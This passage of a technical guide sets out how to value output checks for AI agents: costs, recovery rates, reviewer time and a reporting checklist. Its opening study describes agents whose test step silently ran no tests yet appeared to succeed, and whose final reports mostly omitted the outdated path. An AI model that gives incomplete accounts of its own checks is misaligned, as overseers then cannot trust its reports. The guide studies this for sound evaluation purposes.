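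Agents fixed the bug in 242 of 244 runs with the outdated instruction, 240 of 244 with the corrected one and 242 of 244 without the instruction. Success barely changed because the agents could find the right location by themselves. In 130 of the 133 runs where they used an outdated path, they reached the right tests or folder, typically within two tool calls.

Sonnet showed the clearest extra effort when given the outdated test command, making 7.8 tool calls per run, compared with 5.8 when the command was correct. Mehtiyev and colleagues label all their comparisons of effort exploratory, and this difference is no longer significant after correcting for the number of estimates. Haiku followed the same command just as often, but its runs varied too much to show whether it wasted any effort. No agent used the outdated file location, since none of the tasks needed that file. The outdated procedure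 made no detectable difference overall, though it seemed to add about two calls for both models when the bug report was vague.

The outdated test command also produced some false reassurance. It named a folder that no longer existed, so it ran no tests and ended in an error. But the agents had sent its output through a second command that shortens long text, and the system reported that second command's success. The first check of the fix ran no tests in 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the outdated command and in none of the 40 with the corrected command. Sonnet fixed the bug in all 80 runs, so the success rate does not reflect the empty checks.

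No run corrected the instruction file, and only 21 of the 133 final reports mentioned the outdated path. The agents' task was to fix a bug, so they did nothing wrong, but the next agent to run the tests would get the same error. Mehtiyev and colleagues didn't measure how often agents encounter an outdated line like this in ordinary work, so the total extra work is unknown. The study also covers only three instructions and two models from one company. Still, an output check that corrected the test command would have saved Sonnet about a quarter of its tool calls, with almost no effect on its success.

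### What to record beside success

The table lists seven outcomes that a success rate can leave out. Several overlap, so an evaluator who adds them up without correcting for the overlap will count the same work twice.

| Outcome | How to measure it | How to avoid double counting |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer time | Minutes of active work per task | Subtract the time the same task takes with sound output |
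| Tool calls | Calls per task in the log | Charge only the tools' own fees, because the token bill covers the rest |
| Tokens | All tokens billed for the task | Put the check's own tokens in its running cost |
| Delay | Time from the request to a usable result | Leave out minutes already charged as consumer time |
| False alarms | Sound outputs flagged, and the work each flag causes | Leave out the outputs that rewrites spoil, because V already subtracts them |
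| Defects left for later users | Faulty outputs still in place after the task, and the later tasks that use them | Charge each later task once |
| Irreversible actions before recovery | Payments, messages or deletions between the first use of the defect and its repair | Add the harm to the cost of recovery if the task succeeded, or to the loss if it failed |

Human time is often the largest of these costs. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) had 12 people judge answers from an AI agent that searches the web. With the standard display, they averaged 233 seconds per answer and judged 73% correctly. With a redesigned display, they averaged 221 seconds and judged 77% correctly, but these differences are too small to be reliable with so few people.

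Most of that time isn't caused by errors. With the standard display, people spent 208 seconds on the correct answers they accepted and 271 seconds on the wrong answers they rejected. If the two sets of questions were otherwise similar, finding an error took about one extra minute. An evaluator who attributed the full 271 seconds to the defect would overstate the time needed to notice it more than fourfold. People also spent 252 seconds on the wrong answers they accepted, so an uncorrected defect can waste time as well as make the task fail.

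Software logs cover more users but miss some of the work. Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes*, analysed how long clinicians in Sweden spent editing AI-drafted notes. The median was 93 seconds and the mean 226. The mean is the right figure for total editing time, because a few long edits can take more time than many short ones. But the log left out any reading before the first edit and counted breaks as editing. The analysis also excluded 138,196 notes with no recorded edits, which clinicians might have accepted, edited in another program or thrown away. Some of the authors work for the company that sells the tool.

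Delay needs to be measured separately from editing time. In *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, emergency clinicians finished their notes 3.4 hours earlier with AI drafts because they started them earlier. Among 164 clinicians who wrote notes both with and without drafts, editing took about 19 minutes with a draft and 18 without one.

A fall in review time may also mean that people are checking less. In *Is That Clear?* (2026), people reviewed a model's response for 55 seconds on average if the model had first asked them clarifying questions, and for 81 seconds if it hadn't. They also opened fewer sources when the model had asked questions, 1.1 per response instead of 1.6. The questions may have produced clearer responses or made people more trusting, so an evaluator should report review time together with the share of errors that people catch.

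Some of the extra work falls on people who never use the output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company that set out to double the number of code changes its engineers completed. The company reached that goal in ten months, but the number of changes per reviewer also doubled, and reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. The rates of reversals and later fixes stayed flat, so those measures didn't show the extra load on reviewers.

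Two systems can reach the same reliability with different amounts of human help. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed human review for 39.2% of its cases and the other for 29.6%. The share of cases that need review also depends on how good the reviewers are. In *READY or Not* (2026), lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to reviewers by 23 percentage points.

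### The value of a check in money

Let m be the average cost of a recovery and L the average loss from a defect that nobody corrects. A delivered defect then costs m with probability c and L with probability 1 − c, which makes c·m + (1 − c)·L on average. The check removes V defects per output. If k is the total cost of running the check on one output, its value is

value per output = V × [c·m + (1 − c)·L] − k

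Suppose a recovery in the tool library costs $0.50 in extra calls and an uncorrected defect costs $20. For the agent that recovers from 95% of defects, each delivered defect costs 0.95 × $0.50 + 0.05 × $20 = $1.475 on average. The check removes 0.14 defects per description, so it is worth running if it costs less than about $0.21 per description. An evaluator who counted only failed tasks would set the limit at $0.14.

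| Recovery rate | Saved on recoveries | Saved on failures | Worth running below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | $0.01 | $2.24 | $2.25 |
| 0.60 | $0.04 | $1.12 | $1.16 |
| 0.95 | $0.07 | $0.14 | $0.21 |
| 1.00 | $0.07 | $0 | $0.07 |

The hidden costs barely matter for the weakest agent, but they make up a third of the check's value for the agent with c = 0.95. If an agent repaired every error, the check would have no end-to-end effect, but it would still pay for itself if it cost less than seven cents.

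The formula keeps the earlier assumptions that sound output leads to success and that recovery is the same for all defects, with or without the check. It also assumes that each description serves one task. If 50 tasks used each description and no agent corrected it, as with the outdated instruction files, one repair would help all 50. The check would then be worth running if it cost less than about $10.30 per description. It would need to run again only when the description or the code changed.

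The result is sensitive to c when recovery is high. If a trial can only place c between 0.90 and 0.99, the limit could be anywhere from $0.34 to $0.10.

Rare losses are even harder to measure. If one uncorrected defect in 1,000 caused $20,000 of damage, perhaps by deleting a customer's records, L would double from $20 to $40. Without the check, the agent with c = 0.95 leaves about ten defects uncorrected in 1,000 tasks, so such a loss would occur about once in 100,000 tasks, too rarely to show up in an ordinary trial. The team has to estimate it from past incidents and a list of the irreversible actions its agent can take.

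### What belongs in the running cost

The cost k includes the check's model calls, the rewrites, the delay and the work that false alarms cause. *Sherlock* (2025) found that adding a single verifier raised a task's running time by up to 28.9 times and its price by up to 53.2 times.

When a system regenerates rejected output, every attempt adds to its cost. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) shows that if the check accepts a share s of attempts and each attempt is independent, the system needs 1/s attempts on average. With s = 0.80, each accepted output takes 1.25 generations and 1.25 checks. The system would generate once even without the check, so k includes the extra 0.25 generations and all 1.25 checks. In practice, attempts are rarely independent because a hard case may fail repeatedly, so a log of actual attempts gives a better figure.

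When people handle the flags, their time can cost far more than the model calls. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026), one run of the pipeline cost less than two cents per question, but human auditors judged that 235 of the verifier's 606 flags were mistakes. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026), reviewers needed about ten minutes to decide whether a warning from a bug-finding program was real, or about three minutes if they had a model's explanation.

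The tool library's check flags 200 of 1,000 descriptions. If a developer whose time costs $1 a minute reviewed each flag for ten minutes, k would be at least $2.00 per description, or $0.60 if each review took three minutes. Both are well above the $0.21 limit for the strong agent but below the $2.25 limit for the agent with c = 0.20.

### Keeping, targeting, changing or removing the check

A team should keep the check for everyone if its value is positive for the actual mix of users and limiting it to some users wouldn't save more. The team should weight that mix by tasks rather than users, because one busy agent may do most of the tasks.

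Suppose agents with c = 0.95 do 90% of the tasks, agents with c = 0.20 do the other 10%, and the check runs separately for each task at a cost of $0.30. The average saving is 0.90 × $0.21 + 0.10 × $2.25, or about $0.41, so the check gains about $0.11 per task. A team that tested only the stronger agents would have removed the check. Running it only for the weaker agents gains more, about $0.20 per task averaged over all tasks, because the team stops paying for checks that cost more than they save.

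Targeting the check by user requires measured recovery rates, since users may not know they need help. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing an AI agent. Their confidence was about the same on every task, but the share of defects they detected varied substantially. They ran tests and inspected outputs, but neither produced the evidence that would have exposed a silent defect.

If many users share one stored description, a repair reaches all of them, so the team can't limit the check to some users, but it can still choose which errors to look for. In the earlier example, 18% of descriptions had wrong parameter names and 2% had false claims about the search. The agent corrected all of the wrong names and half of the false claims, and the check repaired 72% of each. Repairing the names saves about $0.06 per description, all from avoided recoveries. Repairing the false claims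 saves about $0.15, although they are only a tenth of the defects. If the sample call that catches wrong names costs $0.10, the team should drop it and keep the comparison with the code.

*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) derives the same rule for choosing between a cheap check and a more thorough one. The thorough check is worth choosing only if its extra cost is no more than the extra loss it prevents. This rule holds when the rate of faulty inputs is fixed. But in a long chain of agents, a better check also lowers the error rate for every later step, so the team has to compare total costs.

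Error rates also vary between sources of output. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of programs that look for false citations, found that LLM checkers cost about 100 times as much as rule-based ones. It concludes that LLM checkers are worth using mainly where false citations are common or where a person later filters out the false alarms. A team could run cheap rule-based checks on everything and use LLM checkers only for sources with a poor record.

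Changing a repairing check to an alerting one makes sense when rewrites are expensive or often wrong and users can fix what they notice. When a warning leads the agent to repair a defect it would have missed, a recovery that costs m replaces a loss of L:

saving from alerts = e·s·q·(1 − d)·(L − m)

For the agent that notices 95% of defects and repairs all of those, alerts save about $0.16 per description, while repairs by the check save $0.21. Alerts are the better choice if they cost at least five cents less to run and handle than repairs. For an agent that notices 80% of defects but can repair only a quarter of those, alerts also save $0.16, but repairs by the check save $2.25.

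Alerts take up people's time even when nothing is wrong. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code. People had written all of the code, but labelling a section as LLM-written made the reviewers look at it for up to 60% longer when the code was complex. Their eye movements showed no sign of more thorough reading. The experiment didn't measure how many faults the reviewers found, so it can't show whether the extra time was wasted.

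More specific warnings may direct attention better, but they still cause unnecessary checks. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw how uncertain a model was about its whole answer reported searching the internet for 51% of wrong answers and 40% of correct ones.

A team should remove the check if k exceeds the saving for every group of users and every type of error, and the uncertainty in the estimates is too small to change that. Before removing it, the team should confirm from the logs that the check ran and its repairs reached the users.

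### When to repeat the test

A new generator changes e, and a new user changes c, m and sometimes L. If a better model halved the share of defective descriptions to 10%, V would fall from 0.14 to about 0.07, and the limit for the strong agent would fall from $0.21 to $0.10. A check that costs $0.15 would then lose money instead of saving it.

An engineer at Anthropic describes using one model to test applications built by another. With Claude Opus 4.5, the tester caught important faults throughout the build. After the upgrade to Opus 4.6, the tester was unnecessary overhead on tasks the builder could now do reliably alone, but it still helped on the hardest parts. The engineer had first tried cutting many components at once and couldn't tell which ones mattered, so he switched to removing one at a time. This is a developer's account of a few builds, not a controlled trial, but the method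 is sound and easy to copy.

After each update, a team can avoid repeating the whole experiment by inspecting a new random sample of outputs to estimate e, running the new agent on a saved set of defects to estimate c and m, and putting these estimates into the formula. If the result is close to k, a full trial is worth running.

### A reporting checklist

A report on an output check should give:

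- the versions of the generator, the check and the consumer, with the dates of the test
- what counted as a defect, and who identified the defects
- the defect rate with the check off and on, including defects the check introduced
- the consumer's success rate in both conditions, with confidence intervals
- noticing and repair rates for each important type of error
- time, tool calls, tokens and delay per task, with means as well as medians
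- false alarms and the work they caused
- defects still in place after the task, and irreversible actions taken before recovery
- the values of m, L and k, with the source of each
- the mix of consumers behind any average, and the changes that would require a new test
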